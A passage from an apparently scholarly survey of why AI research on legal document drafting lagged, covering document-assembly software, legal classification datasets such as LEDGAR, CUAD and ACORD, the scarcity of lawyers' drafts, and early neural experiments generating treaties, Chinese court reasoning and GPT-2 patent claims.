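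*Intelligent Systems for Automated Document Drafting*, an undated project description by Hafner, Lauritsen and Aslam, presents a drafting assistant, still in development, that would rely on several stores of expert knowledge. Building and maintaining such stores took a great deal of work, which was a problem for many of these systems. Hafner, Lauritsen and Aslam planned to explore whether language processing and machine learning could do some of this work, and it was the main use they had in mind for machine learning. For routine transactions such as the purchase of a house, they expected automated drafting to cut the time from a day to a few minutes.

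### HotDocs and Contract Express

The programs that lawyers bought were simpler. HotDocs grew out of a project at Brigham Young University's law school in the 1970s and went on sale under that name in 1993. A template author writes IF and REPEAT instructions much like Sprowl's, and the program asks the user for the missing information. In 2009, thirty years after Sprowl's article, Lauritsen and Gordon reported in *Toward a General Theory of Document Modeling* that HotDocs was the most widely used program of its kind and that the common approach was still to embed step-by-step instructions in a model document. They added that an author using such programs cannot easily require a clause in a contract without also specifying where it goes.

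Business Integrity launched Contract Express in 2001 under the name DealBuilder. When Thomson Reuters bought the company in 2015, LawNext (2015) listed 19 law firms among its customers, including Clifford Chance and Latham & Watkins. Lawyers mark up a template in Microsoft Word, and the program creates a questionnaire from the markup. Thomson Reuters' *Time to Revisit Document Assembly?*, a 2017 sales brochure, calls this capability unique, although Sprowl's processor had also generated its questions from a form that a lawyer had marked up.

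The brochure is more useful for explaining why many law firms had given up on earlier products in the 1990s. Most of those products needed specialist programmers, who often misunderstood what the lawyers wanted. Testing and correction took so long that a template could need updating before the last round of changes was finished. Firms that charged by the hour also had little reason to save time, especially when a lawyer had to give up paid work to prepare the template. Thomson Reuters was selling a replacement for these products and had an interest in making them look bad, but Sprowl had described some of the same problems in 1979. He noted that a lawyer behind on work could keep putting off the week needed to set up the computer.

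Bank lending in London was an exception. Thomson Reuters explains in a brochure that standard forms from the Loan Market Association let investment banks compare law firms on price and speed. With prices fixed, a firm could make more money by drafting faster. Clifford Chance, one of the first firms to license Contract Express, had automated over 800 of its model agreements by the time of the brochure. Thomson Reuters says these accounted for roughly 40% of the firm's transactional documents.

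### Could templates explain the delay?

Templates could handle complicated documents. In LegalSifter's *Document Assembly or Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Ken Adams, a contract-drafting specialist who sells templates, describes an automated confidentiality agreement. Switching it from protecting one party's information to protecting both parties' made more than 700 changes to the underlying document. A lawyer making those changes by hand would probably miss some. Adams was replying to the legal scholar Jorge Contreras, who considers document assembly useful for leases and employment agreements but generally unable to produce more complex business contracts. The example does not show that building the template was worth the money.

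Stanford Law School's draft gives a more practical test. The best documents to automate consist mostly of standard text and routine additions. Whether a template pays off depends on its development cost, the number of documents each lawyer produces and the market value of those documents. So a firm may sensibly automate a very long, frequently used loan agreement and leave a short but unusual settlement to a lawyer. The clinic had reached much the same conclusion when it left out its less repetitive cases.

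Sprowl conceded that even most wills need some customising that nobody can anticipate. The lawyer could revise the finished will in a word processor, but the program could not help with the new wording. Deciding on the wording could be harder than automating it. Adams Drafting's *Document Assembly Is Easy, Contracts Are Hard* blames the disappointing sales of document assembly on the difficulty of contracts and calls the technology itself straightforward.

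The evidence on how many lawyers used templates is thin. Stanford's directory of legal technology listed around 250 document automation companies in 2021, but many small companies may have few users in total. LegalSifter reports that Contreras cites a survey from the same year in which 36% of respondents used such software in their practices. Adams thinks the technology has long underperformed and quotes Catherine Bamford, a leading specialist, who said in 2023 that most lawyers still found a precedent and edited it by hand. The survey result and Bamford's statement can both be true, since a lawyer can use a template for one kind of document and copy precedents for all the others. Either way, researchers still had plenty of drafting to work on.

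Several researchers saw the weaknesses of existing programs as a reason for more research. Gordon wanted to make legal assumptions explicit, and Hafner, Lauritsen and Aslam wanted to reduce the work of maintaining expert knowledge. None of the researchers discussed here says that templates made text generation unnecessary.

The timing also counts against explanation 5. Gordon noted in 1989 that very little published work applied AI to constructing legal documents and that most research on legal expert systems dealt with deciding cases. By Gordon's account, practising lawyers had only recently started using document assembly. So AI researchers already preferred to study deciding cases rather than drafting before templates were common in practice. This supports explanation 4, that researchers chose tasks for their own reasons, at least for the years before statistical methods took over.

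Templates could still have had an indirect effect. They worked best on repetitive documents, which would also have been the easiest for an early language model to imitate. This would have left researchers looking for a useful application with the documents that needed the most judgment, where weak models were least likely to succeed. This is plausible, but no source shows a researcher reasoning this way.

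The closest thing to evidence that customers were content with templates comes from Betts and Jaep (2017). In *The Dawn of Fully Automated Contract Drafting*, they observed that contract drafting software seemed to have reached a plateau while machine learning kept improving contract review software. The plateau could also have occurred because drafting was harder to learn. Betts and Jaep thought that machine learning could eventually automate drafting completely, but they expected intellectual property, ethics and access to data to delay it.

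## Classification datasets and the shortage of open drafts

Contract review software could improve through machine learning because its developers could get training examples. They could give a lawyer a stack of contracts, ask which clauses dealt with termination, and train a classifier on the answers. To train a drafting program the same way, they would have needed lawyers' instructions and the documents the lawyers wrote in response. Law firms and companies had plenty of these but kept them private. According to explanation 2, this shortage held back research on drafting.

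### Document review in litigation

In American litigation, each side may have to hand over thousands of emails and other documents that bear on the dispute. It can hold back privileged ones, such as confidential advice from its lawyers, so somebody has to separate these from the rest. In *Natural Language Processing in Legal Tech*, Frankenreiter and Nyarko use this sorting as their main example of legal work that suits machine learning. Lawyers label a sample of the documents as privileged or not privileged. The software turns each document into numbers, in the simplest case by recording which words it contains, and learns which patterns go with which label. It then labels the documents that nobody has read.

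The usual scores for this kind of work are precision and recall. Suppose a collection contains 100 privileged documents and the software flags 80, of which 60 really are privileged. Its precision is 60/80, or 75%, and its recall is 60/100, or 60%. Researchers often combine the two into a single figure called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here F1 is about 0.67. Anyone with the labels can calculate it quickly, which makes systems easy to compare. From 2006 to 2011, the Text Retrieval Conference, a series of shared tests organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, had a track for legal document review. Teams searched the same large collections, including documents from tobacco litigation, and assessors judged which results were relevant.

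Frankenreiter and Nyarko argue that language processing works best on prediction and classification tasks for which people have, or can produce, a lot of labelled data. Document review meets this condition because a party that needs more training data can pay someone to label more documents. Review is also easier because a fairly small set of words and phrases usually shows how to label a document. Frankenreiter and Nyarko do not apply the argument to drafting in any detail, but drafting is less suitable in both respects. A reviewer may need a minute to label an email, while a lawyer may need a day to write one new contract for a training set, and a contract is not good just because it contains certain phrases.

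### Summaries made of copied sentences

Early legal summarisers mostly worked by classification, although a summary, like a draft, is a new piece of writing. *Extractive Summarisation of Legal Texts* (Hachey and Grover, 2006) describes one built for judgments of the House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom. These judgments averaged 525 sentences. One classifier labelled each sentence with one of seven roles, such as recounting the facts, describing earlier proceedings or deciding the appeal. Another estimated whether the sentence belonged in a summary. The program then copied out the highest-rated sentences.

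Two annotators marked the roles by hand, and the experiments used 40 of these judgments, containing just over 10,000 sentences. To find out which sentences belonged in a summary, annotators matched the sentences of 47 judgments with those of their existing professional summaries. The best classifier for roles used only the position of each sentence and reached an F1 of 65.4 out of 100, compared with 12.0 for always choosing the most common role. Choosing sentences for the summary was harder, and although about 71% of the program's choices were right, it found only 17% of the sentences it should have chosen.

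Even a perfect classifier could not have reproduced the professional summaries, because only 41% of their sentences matched a single sentence in the judgment. Most of the others combined several sentences, sometimes from different judges' speeches, so someone had to write them.

Hachey and Grover say they treated the problem as classification because it was "straightforward to evaluate" and many algorithms already existed, whereas researchers had not agreed on a good way to evaluate summaries. They also thought law required more accuracy than a program could yet achieve in a summary that people would rely on instead of the judgment. These reasons fit explanations 1 and 3 better than explanation 2, since Hachey and Grover had professional summaries to learn from.

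### Predicting human rights decisions

*Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues, 2016) was the first systematic attempt to predict this court's decisions from text alone. Its dataset contained 584 cases under three articles of the European Convention on Human Rights, which cover inhuman treatment, fair trials, and private and family life. The court had found a violation in half the cases under each article. The input was text from the published judgment, excluding the part that announced the decision, and the label was "violation" or "no violation".

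A standard classifier learned to separate the two kinds of case using the short word sequences in each text and its topics, which are groups of words that tend to occur in similar contexts. It was right 79% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

The labels were easy to get, because every judgment states whether the court found a violation, but the right input was much harder to get. Aletras and colleagues used the judgment as a rough substitute for the application and the parties' arguments, an approach of the kind Mahari and colleagues criticise. COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law, raises a similar objection in its review of a later collection of datasets that includes cases from the same court. The shortage of lawyers' working documents affected judgment prediction too, but researchers went ahead with a substitute.

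Frankenreiter and Nyarko doubt that labels are enough for predicting judgments. If the only rule of the road were a speed limit of 50 miles per hour, a classifier could learn from past cases that drivers who went 60 usually lost, without being told the rule. But people can be negligent in an unlimited number of ways, and no collection of past cases will include them all. A program would need something like legal reasoning to deal with a new one. If this is right, judgment prediction was a poor choice of task for the technology of the time, and its easily obtained labels made it look easier than it was.

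### Labels from headings and labels from lawyers

Contracts often contain labels too. For *LEDGAR*, Tuggener, von Däniken and colleagues (2020) downloaded 117,578 contracts that companies had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) between 2016 and 2019. The provisions in these contracts often begin with a heading in bold or underlined type, such as "Governing Law". A program found the headings by their formatting and used each one as the label for the text after it. After removing duplicates and unusual headings, they had 846,274 provisions with 12,608 different labels, without having to label any by hand.

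On a smaller set with the 13 most common labels, a compact version of BERT reached an F1 of 0.95, and a much simpler statistical method that used only word frequencies reached 0.93. Classification attracted researchers before good language models existed partly because a method that ignores word order, and so could never write a contract, could still label one almost as well as BERT.

Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues (2020), in *LEGAL-BERT*, used public contracts differently. They trained versions of BERT on 12 gigabytes of legal text, including legislation, court cases and 76,366 American contracts, which made up the largest share. This training needed no labels. They then tested the models on three labelled datasets:

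- EU laws, with their subjects as labels
- European human rights cases, with the violations that the court found as labels
- passages from contracts, with labels for details such as the parties and the terms of a lease

The legal versions of BERT were trained on a large amount of legal text but scored only modestly higher than ordinary BERT, by 0.2 percentage points on EU laws, 0.8 to 2.5 on human rights cases and 1.1 to 1.8 on contracts.

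Some labels were expensive to produce. For *CUAD*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) worked with law students and lawyers to label 510 contracts for 41 things that a reviewer would look for, such as a renewal term or a ban on competing with the other party. The students had 70 to 100 hours of training and followed more than 100 pages of instructions. The dataset has 13,101 labelled clauses. Hendrycks and colleagues valued it at over $2 million, based on at least four reviews of each of 9,283 pages, at five to ten minutes per review and $500 an hour. Those figures give a range of about $1.5 million to $3.1 million.

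*CUAD* gives a model a contract and a question about one of the 41 categories, and the model has to highlight the relevant passage, if there is one. A highlight counts as correct if at least half of the distinct words across it and the lawyers' passage appear in both. Word overlap is a safer measure here than it is for generated text, because the model can only select words already in the contract. When the models were set to find 80% of the relevant passages, 8.2% of what the basic version of BERT highlighted was relevant, compared with 44.0% for the best model.

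*LexGLUE* then brought seven datasets together so that researchers could compare models across several legal tasks. Its main score was F1, and all seven tasks required the model to choose from fixed options:

| Dataset | Input | Label | Where the label came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECtHR A | Facts of a human rights case | Articles violated | The court's decision |
| ECtHR B | Facts of a human rights case | Articles allegedly violated | The court's records |
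| SCOTUS | US Supreme Court opinion | Subject area | An existing database of the court's cases |
| EUR-LEX | EU law | Subjects | The EU's own index |
| LEDGAR | Contract provision | Type of provision | The provision's heading |
| UNFAIR-ToS | Sentence from online terms of service | Type of unfair term, if any | Human annotators |
| CaseHOLD | Passage that cites an earlier case | Which of five statements gives that case's ruling | The opinion containing the citation |

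Only the unfair terms dataset needed people to label text for research. For the other six, researchers could reuse labels that courts, officials, scholars or drafters had already produced for their own purposes.

Chalkidis and colleagues considered adding *CUAD* to *LexGLUE* but left it out, partly because some of its labels looked inconsistent and partly because every model scored badly on it. They also worried that more demanding tasks would put off newcomers to legal NLP. This was reasonable for an introductory benchmark, but it meant that the field's standard test favoured tasks that existing models could already do fairly well. Four years later, *ContractEval* (2025) used *CUAD* to test large language models on finding clauses that carry legal risk.

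### What a drafting example would contain

Take the earlier example of the supplier who wants four months' notice from a customer and payment for finished work. To train a model to write that clause, a researcher would want an example containing:

- the supplier's instructions and the relevant facts, such as how long it takes to hire staff
- the rest of the agreement, including its defined terms
- the precedent that the lawyer started from, if there was one
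- the governing law and anything the customer had already refused or accepted
- the clause that the lawyer wrote in response

Later versions of the clause would also be useful, particularly with comments explaining the changes. They would show the model what a more experienced lawyer corrected and what the supplier gave up in negotiation.

A public filing usually contains only the signed contract. Suppose a supplier told its lawyer to ask for four months' notice, the customer objected, and the two sides settled on two. The filing would show only the two-month clause. Even if a researcher obtained the supplier's instructions and paired them with this clause, a model trained on the pair would learn to write "two months" when a client asks for four. The researcher would need the lawyer's first draft, which companies do not normally file.

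Pleadings avoid part of this problem because one side writes them without negotiating the text with the other, and many become public once filed. But Frankenreiter and Nyarko note that commercial databases and the US federal courts' system charge for access to legal documents, and that hardly anyone systematically collects information from the early stages of a dispute. A researcher might therefore get the finished pleading but not the client's account of events or the evidence the lawyer chose to leave out.

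Lawyers also have strong reasons not to share their drafts. Their clients' instructions are usually privileged, and Wang and colleagues describe the vast majority of commercial contracts as confidential. Frankenreiter and Nyarko think law firms are especially well placed to supply representative contracts for benchmarks but generally have no incentive to do so. Classification researchers seldom needed law firms' help, because judgments include their outcomes and clauses often have headings, which can serve as labels.

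### What a private collection was worth

Elwany, Moore and Oberoi (2019), in *BERT Goes to Law School*, measured how much a private collection of contracts could help. They worked at Lexion, which sold software for organising contracts, and had hundreds of thousands of agreements. They continued BERT's training on 20 sentences from each agreement, skipping the opening because it tends to be repetitive. They then used a few thousand labelled agreements to train and test the model on one task, predicting whether an agreement ended after a fixed time or renewed automatically.

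A simple neural network without BERT reached an F1 of 0.845, and ordinary BERT reached 0.894. Further training on the private agreements raised this to 0.898 with a small collection and 0.901 with a large one. BERT, which anyone could download, thus added 0.049, while the private agreements added at most 0.007. Elwany and colleagues call the smaller gain marginal but practically valuable, and conclude that a large legal collection gives a company a significant competitive advantage. They had a commercial interest in that conclusion, and the figures support it only weakly.

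Hendrycks and colleagues got a similar result with public contracts. Training a model on about 8 gigabytes of unlabelled contracts before testing it on *CUAD* raised its main score from 42.6 to 45.2. Using ten times as many labelled contracts raised the score much more, from 27.6 to 42.6. For classification, then, labels were scarcer and more useful than unlabelled contracts.

These results may not carry over to drafting. Ordinary BERT could already recognise an automatic renewal clause fairly well, which is all a classifier has to do. A drafting model has to write the clause, so it might gain more from training on thousands of examples. Neither experiment tested this, because neither used a model built to generate text.

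### The Pile of Law

By 2022, Henderson, Krass and colleagues had gathered about 256 gigabytes of legal text for *Pile of Law*, far more than was used for *LEGAL-BERT*. It came from 35 sources, including court opinions and filings, contracts, statutes and regulations. All of it was already public, but nobody had put it together on this scale for research.

Henderson and colleagues had a collection that included both contracts and court filings, but the first model they trained on it was an encoder, similar to the large version of BERT, that could not draft either. It performed about as well as smaller models trained on more specialised legal text. Not too much should be made of the choice of an encoder, because the model was a side experiment in a study mainly about filtering private and offensive material out of training data.

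The Pile of Law gave researchers more finished documents, from which a model could learn what contracts and filings look like. It did not solve the problem of missing instructions, so a model trained on those documents would still have few examples of how a client's request turns into a document.

### ACORD

Wang and colleagues built *ACORD* specifically to support contract drafting, but its task is retrieval. The input is a lawyer's query, such as "indemnification of first party claims", and a collection of clauses. The label is a rating from one to five stars for how well each clause answers the query.

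The dataset has 114 queries and more than 126,000 query-clause pairs. Lawyers did not rate most of these pairs individually, because the one-star clauses came from unrelated categories and Wang and colleagues could safely assume they were irrelevant. About 3,000 clauses received two stars or more, and two attorneys and a trained student rated each of these. Even so, Wang and colleagues estimate that the work would have cost over $1 million at normal rates. The raters disagreed significantly on 21% of their ratings, which suggests that lawyers often differ over what makes a good precedent.

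The best system used a small model to find likely clauses and GPT-4o to rank them. It scored 79.1% on a standard measure of ranking, but only 17.2% on a measure of how many of its first five results had five stars, adjusted for queries with fewer than five such clauses. Wang and colleagues consider the lower figure more relevant to drafting, since a less experienced lawyer might mistake a mediocre clause near the top of the list for a good one. Several models even scored zero on the query "as-is clause", which a simple keyword search would have handled almost perfectly.

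*ACORD* therefore covers the stage of drafting where a lawyer looks for a precedent. It does not include the client's aims or a lawyer's adaptation of the clause, so a model could not learn the rest of drafting from it. About 400 of its contracts came from *CUAD*, and another 50 were terms of service that large companies had published online.

### Would more drafts have made a difference?

Explanation 2 is accurate about how few complete examples of drafting researchers had, but less convincing as a reason for not starting. Tuggener and colleagues found over 117,000 contracts in only about four years of SEC filings, and companies had been filing electronically since the 1990s. At the same rate, several hundred thousand contracts would have been public before 2020. A generative model can learn from contracts without labels or instructions, so the contracts used to train the encoder in *LEGAL-BERT*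 would have worked as well for training a generative model.

*LEDGAR* even offered simple pairs for drafting. A classifier predicts a provision's heading, but a researcher could reverse the pair and train a model to write a provision from a heading, and some later trained clause generators on *LEDGAR*. The quality of the data alone does not explain why researchers were slower to try drafting. A heading such as "Termination" is a very poor substitute for a client's instructions, but researchers had also accepted a poor substitute for briefs when they predicted judgments.

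Researchers could also have commissioned examples. At the $500 an hour that Hendrycks and colleagues assumed, $2 million would pay for 4,000 hours of a lawyer's time. If a short agreement took four hours to write from invented instructions, that would produce 1,000 drafts without revealing any client's secrets. A thousand drafts might not have been enough to train a good model in 2021, and invented instructions would lack some of the complications of real ones, but the drafts would have been enough for a useful test. *CUAD* involved work on this scale for contract review, so the lack of a similar collection for drafting was partly a matter of priorities.

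The timing also fits poorly with explanation 2. In 2025, Wang and colleagues still attributed the neglect of contract drafting to a lack of specialised benchmark datasets, yet Hartung and colleagues had found rapid growth in research on text generation since 2022. If the shortage had been the main obstacle, this research should not have grown until someone released a large set of instructions and drafts, but it grew while most of those documents remained private. However, AI companies do not fully disclose their training data, so general-purpose models may have learned from drafting examples that academic researchers never had.

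Wang and colleagues' complaint is about benchmarks as much as training data. A researcher in 2020 could have trained a model on public contracts and got it to write a termination clause, but without drafting instructions and a lawyer's answer to them, the researcher would have had no easy way to tell whether the clause was any good.

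## Early neural experiments on treaties, court opinions and patents

Between 2016 and 2020, a few researchers trained neural networks to write investment treaties, the reasoning in Chinese criminal judgments, American patent claims and American court opinions, although they had no good way to judge the results. These experiments are the most direct evidence on explanation 1, that models could not write well enough, because they show what the models of the time produced.

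### Treaties, one character at a time

In a bilateral investment treaty, two states agree on how each will treat investors from the other. Negotiating one is costly and complicated, and the more powerful state has an advantage. In *Can Robots Write Treaties?*, the legal scholars Alschner and Skougarevskiy (2016) proposed using software for part of the work. They hoped it could write a compromise draft based on what the two states had signed before, so that neither side had to start from the other's preferred form.

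They used a character-level recurrent neural network, which processes a text one character at a time. At each step it combines the new character with a list of numbers, called its state, that summarises what came before. From the updated state it calculates a probability for every possible next character:

stateₜ = f(stateₜ₋₁, characterₜ)

P(characterₜ₊₁) = g(stateₜ)

Training adjusts f and g to give higher probabilities to the characters that actually come next in the treaties. After "Neither Party shall expropriat", the word could be "expropriate" or "expropriation", but a verb has to follow "shall", so a well-trained network will give "e" a much higher probability than "i". The software generates text as GPT-2 does, but one character at a time. It has no built-in dictionary or grammar, so the network has to learn spelling, sentence structure and legal phrasing from the treaties.

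Alschner and Skougarevskiy's neural network could write single treaty articles that they considered to be of "lawyer-like quality", which they credit to the formulaic language of treaties. The same kind of network did much worse on less repetitive writing. Nextgov's *A Computer Tried (and Failed) to Write This Article* (2016) describes how the journalist Adrienne LaFrance had one trained on her own work. The training text came to 532,519 words, according to Best Practice AI, and the software was Torch-RNN, a free package that Alschner and Skougarevskiy also used. The output included the phrase "models are technologication of the same". The two experiments may have used different settings, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the treaties' stock wording partly explains the better results.

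Others had noticed that legal text was a promising starting point. In November 2015 YerevaNN (2015), a blog on neural networks, described training a similar network on the Armenian constitution. The text was only 440 kilobytes, less than half the recommended minimum, but it had a very small vocabulary and a fairly simple structure.

Whole treaties were much harder. Alschner and Skougarevskiy report that the network failed to put them together in a legally sensible way. For example, it could cover the same issue more than once, whereas a treaty normally has one article on expropriation and one on settling disputes. A network that predicts only the next character has no list of articles to work through, and it learns mostly from nearby text. In a later version of the system, each training sequence was 200 characters long, or about 30 words. The network's state can carry some information further,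 but training on such short sequences does little to teach it to follow a definition from several pages earlier.

Alschner and Skougarevskiy avoided this problem by letting the user plan the treaty. The user chose the topics, and the software trained a separate network on existing articles about each one. It then compared the output with a real treaty the user had picked as a reference and kept the output that matched it most closely.

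### Reweighting and filtering the treaties

The following year they developed this method further in *Towards an Automated Production of Legal Texts Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017). Much of what follows comes from COHUBICOL's *Mapping BITs RNN framework and dedicated tool* (2022), a review that quotes the paper at length.

The corpus contained 1,628 treaties in English, split into 22,632 articles. A program with hand-written rules labelled each article by issue, such as definitions, expropriation or dispute settlement, and by sub-issue. The first stage of the drafting system was therefore classification, the most common task in the field.

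One weakness of the earlier work was repetitive output. Another was a bias towards older treaties, because states had signed far more treaties in some years than in others and the network mostly learned the practice of the busy years. Alschner and Skougarevskiy dealt with this by repeating treaties from quieter years in the training data. The weight of a treaty depended on the year of signature:

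weight = ½ × (number of treaties in the busiest year − number of treaties in this treaty's year)

If the busiest year had 100 treaties, a treaty from a year with 20 would get a weight of 40, and one from a year with 90 would get a weight of 5. The program turned the weights into whole numbers and kept at least one copy of every treaty. Alschner and Skougarevskiy say this gave the greatest weight to the most recent treaties and to those from years with few treaties. But the formula doesn't account for recency, so an early treaty would get the same weight as a recent one if both years had the same number of treaties.

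For each issue, the trained network then produced 150 texts of 100,000 characters. It used a "temperature" of 0.5, a setting that controls how often the software picks less likely characters. In the standard method, this value squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, so the software still picks less likely characters, but less often. Three characters with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would end up with about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02.

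This gave the filter 15 million characters to choose from on each issue. It used two measures of how far each generated clause was from the matching clause in the user's chosen treaties. For the first, it broke both texts into every possible run of five characters and calculated the Jaccard distance:

distance = 1 − (runs that occur in both texts ÷ runs that occur in either text)

The second measure represented each word as a list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it, averaged these lists over each clause and compared the averages. Two clauses about similar things could therefore score as similar even if they used different words.

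An online demonstration let users simulate bargaining power with a slider. Moving the slider towards one country changed the set of treaties in the comparison, so the filter favoured clauses closer to that country's past practice.

Selecting from such a large pool must have helped, since the network could write many bad clauses as long as it also wrote a good one. But the filter favors clauses that resemble the one in the chosen treaty, so a word-for-word copy would have a distance of zero and beat anything the network wrote. A clause could also differ from the treaty's only by a missing "not", which would hardly affect either measure.

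The tests had a similar limitation. Alschner and Skougarevskiy ran their rule-based labelling program on the generated texts and compared the mix of issues with the mix in real treaties. The reweighted network came closer to the real proportions, and they concluded that its texts were no longer repetitive and conveyed meaningful legal concepts. The generated treaties covered the right subjects, but they could still have got the substance wrong. The system also predicted the terms of an investment treaty between the United States and China, but the two countries were still negotiating it, so there was no final text to check the prediction against.

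COHUBICOL makes three criticisms of the system. The system relies on past treaties as a guide to future ones, so it cannot take account of a state's current negotiating policy. It writes clause by clause, although a treaty has to work as a whole. It also treats the relationship between a state's bargaining power and treaty terms as linear, which COHUBICOL doubts.

The second criticism is the most serious for drafting. The user's list of topics prevents duplicate articles but cannot make the articles consistent. If the definitions article limits "investment" to companies in which the investor holds a majority stake, the network that writes the disputes article might still give minority shareholders a right to sue, because it was trained only on other disputes articles. The filter would not catch the conflict, because it also checks one clause at a time.

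The first criticism is that the training treaties lacked necessary information. If a government had changed its position last month, even a better network trained on the same treaties would not reflect the change. A negotiator could only convey it by choosing different treaties for the system to imitate.

### Reasons for a criminal charge

Chinese criminal judgments, unlike treaties, describe a situation and then give the text written in response to it. In *Interpretable Charge Predictions for Criminal Cases*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2018) used the facts of a case to generate the "court view", the passage in which the judge explains the charge. In one of their examples, the defendant Chen and eight or nine other men stopped a motorcycle and beat its passenger with a steel pipe and a knife, causing a minor wound. According to the court view, Chen ignored the law and, with others, intentionally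 wounded someone with equipment, which amounts to intentional assault.

Ye and colleagues generated only the reasons and took the charge as given. They wanted to explain the output of programs that predict charges and to save judges work on simple, common cases. Branting and colleagues had pursued the second aim in the 1990s with a hand-built grammar for court orders.

In mathematical terms, the task is to find the most probable reasons y, given the facts x and the charge v:

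ŷ = arg max P(y | x, v)

The software cannot calculate this probability for every possible passage. It writes one word at a time and keeps the five most promising partial passages at each step, then chooses the most probable finished one.

The model had two recurrent networks, one to encode the facts and one to generate the reasons. An attention mechanism connected them by calculating, for each new word, how much weight to give each part of the facts. When the model generates text about an injury, for example, most of the weight should fall on the words that describe the injury. Ye and colleagues also gave each charge its own list of numbers, which influenced every word the model generated.

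The charge mattered because the facts often left out something that the reasons had to contain. Descriptions of intentional and negligent homicide may both include only the fact that one person killed another. If the charge is intentional homicide, the reasons must mention the intention to kill, which a summary of those facts would leave out.

Ye and colleagues got their data from China Judgements Online, a government website. In these judgments, the facts began with a standard phrase meaning "our court identified that", and the reasons came between another standard phrase and the charge, so a program could extract both without anyone labelling them. The resulting dataset had 153,706 cases for training and 9,123 for testing. The facts averaged 220 words and the reasons 31.

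The researchers kept the task manageable by using only cases with one defendant and one charge, cutting off the facts after 256 words, and replacing names, numbers and dates with placeholders. The model therefore did not have to identify who had done what to whom in a complicated case, or reproduce dates correctly.

Three people who knew the task well then rated 100 passages from each method for fluency and accuracy, on a scale of one to five, and judged whether each passage was fit to use. Some of the results were:

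| Method | BLEU | Accuracy (out of 5) | Fit to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the reasons from the most similar case with the same charge | 42.8 | 3.90 | 50% |
| Basic network, without attention or the charge | 38.4 | 4.07 | 62% |
| Network with attention, without the charge | 44.1 | 4.25 | 64% |
| Network with attention and the charge | 45.8 | 4.54 | 72% |

All four methods scored at least 4.93 for fluency, so by 2018 a neural network could write a sentence of Chinese legal reasoning about as fluently as a judge. The remaining problems were with content. The full model scored highest for accuracy, but the raters would still have rejected more than a quarter of its passages.

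The wording was also repetitive. In theft cases, the court's reasons usually begin with the statement that the defendant intended to take illegal possession of the property. Even copying the reasons from a random case with the same charge gave a BLEU score of 24.9, compared with 6.4 when the case was chosen from all charges. Much of what the model learned was probably which stock phrases go with which charge.

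Ye and colleagues compared six methods and concluded that word-overlap scores follow human judgment closely, but their results include an exception. A passage copied from a similar case has the right phrases but may describe someone else's crime. Copied passages scored higher than the basic network's output on BLEU and all three versions of ROUGE, but raters found them less accurate and less often fit to use.

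The quality of the model's output fell sharply when the judge's own reasons were longer than about 30 words. The model also had trouble with conclusions that the facts implied but did not state. For example, if a thief had stolen several times, the reasons should say "several times", but the facts might just describe each theft. The model included the term in only 42.4% of the cases that needed it. Ye and colleagues suggest adding a rule to count the thefts, which is how Sprowl's will program would have done it in 1979.

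Ye and colleagues also gave the model false charges. When the facts described an intentional injury but the charge supplied was intentional homicide, the model wrote that the defendant had intentionally and illegally deprived someone of life and had caused one person slight injury. They think users could take such a contradiction as a sign that a predicted charge is wrong. The result also shows that the model wrote reasons for whatever charge it was given, even one that the facts ruled out. A judge who used it would have to decide the case first and could not treat the fluent explanation as support for the decision.

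### Patent claims from GPT-2

The treaty and court view networks learned language only from legal documents. OpenAI trained GPT-2, which it began to release in 2019, on 40 gigabytes of web text. In *Patent Claim Generation by Fine-Tuning OpenAI GPT-2*, Lee and Hsiang (2019) trained it further on patent claims.

A patent claim defines what the patent protects. It has to be a single sentence, so it can be very long, and drafters break it into shorter pieces, often one for each part of the invention or step of a process. Lee and Hsiang took 555,890 first claims from American patents granted in 2013. They marked where each claim starts and ends and where it breaks into pieces, which they call spans.

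OpenAI was releasing GPT-2 in stages because of concerns about misuse, and had shared the two largest versions only with selected partners. Lee and Hsiang used the larger of the two public versions, which had 345 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They trained it on Google Colab, a free service that limited sessions to 12 hours, and had to start each one by hand. Their longest training run took about 18 days. In 2019, a researcher with almost no budget could run a drafting experiment, but only slowly and with a medium-sized model.

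To see how quickly GPT-2 adapted, the researchers examined its output after each of the first 100 training steps and counted the start, end and span markers. The first text that looked like a claim appeared at step 36. It described a hand-held mobile device comprising "a second hand with an articulated index finger", followed by a confusing series of rotators and pivot points. The markers were in sensible places, and the text had the vocabulary and rhythm of a claim, but no one could have built the device it described.

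Lee and Hsiang were surprised that GPT-2 needed so few training steps to produce text resembling patent claims. They did not know how many patents were in the web text it had originally been trained on, and if there were many, the speed would be less remarkable. The speed also depended on the size of the adjustments at each step. When they made these ten times smaller, nothing like a claim appeared in the first 100 steps.

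After training the model further, the researchers generated 90 claims without giving it a subject, and published all of them. They judged a significant number to be acceptable. Their example of a good claim, which they describe as coherent and free of obvious errors, is a method for a mobile phone to communicate with a base station. The phone sends a request to enter a high power state, receives another request to enter that state, checks whether it is on standby, and enters the high power state if it is. The steps are grammatical and come in a plausible order, but neither request affects the check or what the phone finally does, so a patent attorney might ask why the requests are in the claim.

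Many of the other claims were poor. Some were too long to follow or drifted from their starting point, and others repeated themselves. One had a step for "generating the sequence of data packets from the sequence of data packets".

Lee and Hsiang also gave the model short openings to continue. Given "A deep learning method for drones", it produced seven steps about grids and cells, including the calculation of "total distance durations". None of the steps mentions a drone or deep learning. Lee and Hsiang described the quality of the result as reasonable, and found that the model generally had more trouble staying relevant with longer openings.

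A patent attorney starts with an invention and has to describe it broadly enough to stop competitors from copying it, but narrowly enough to exclude what already exists. Lee and Hsiang's model instead generated claims for things nobody had invented. They intended it for what they call augmented inventing, where the software suggests the next phrase, or even a new idea, to an inventor who does not yet have a complete plan. An unexpected claim might be useful for this purpose, but the experiment provides little evidence about whether GPT-2 could have drafted a claim for a real client.

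### A score for patent claims

Lee and Hsiang had judged the claims by reading them and left a numerical measure of quality to later work. They tried to supply one the same year, in *Measuring Patent Claim Generation by Span Relevancy* (2019). They could not use BLEU or ROUGE, because a claim for an imaginary invention has no reference text to compare it with.

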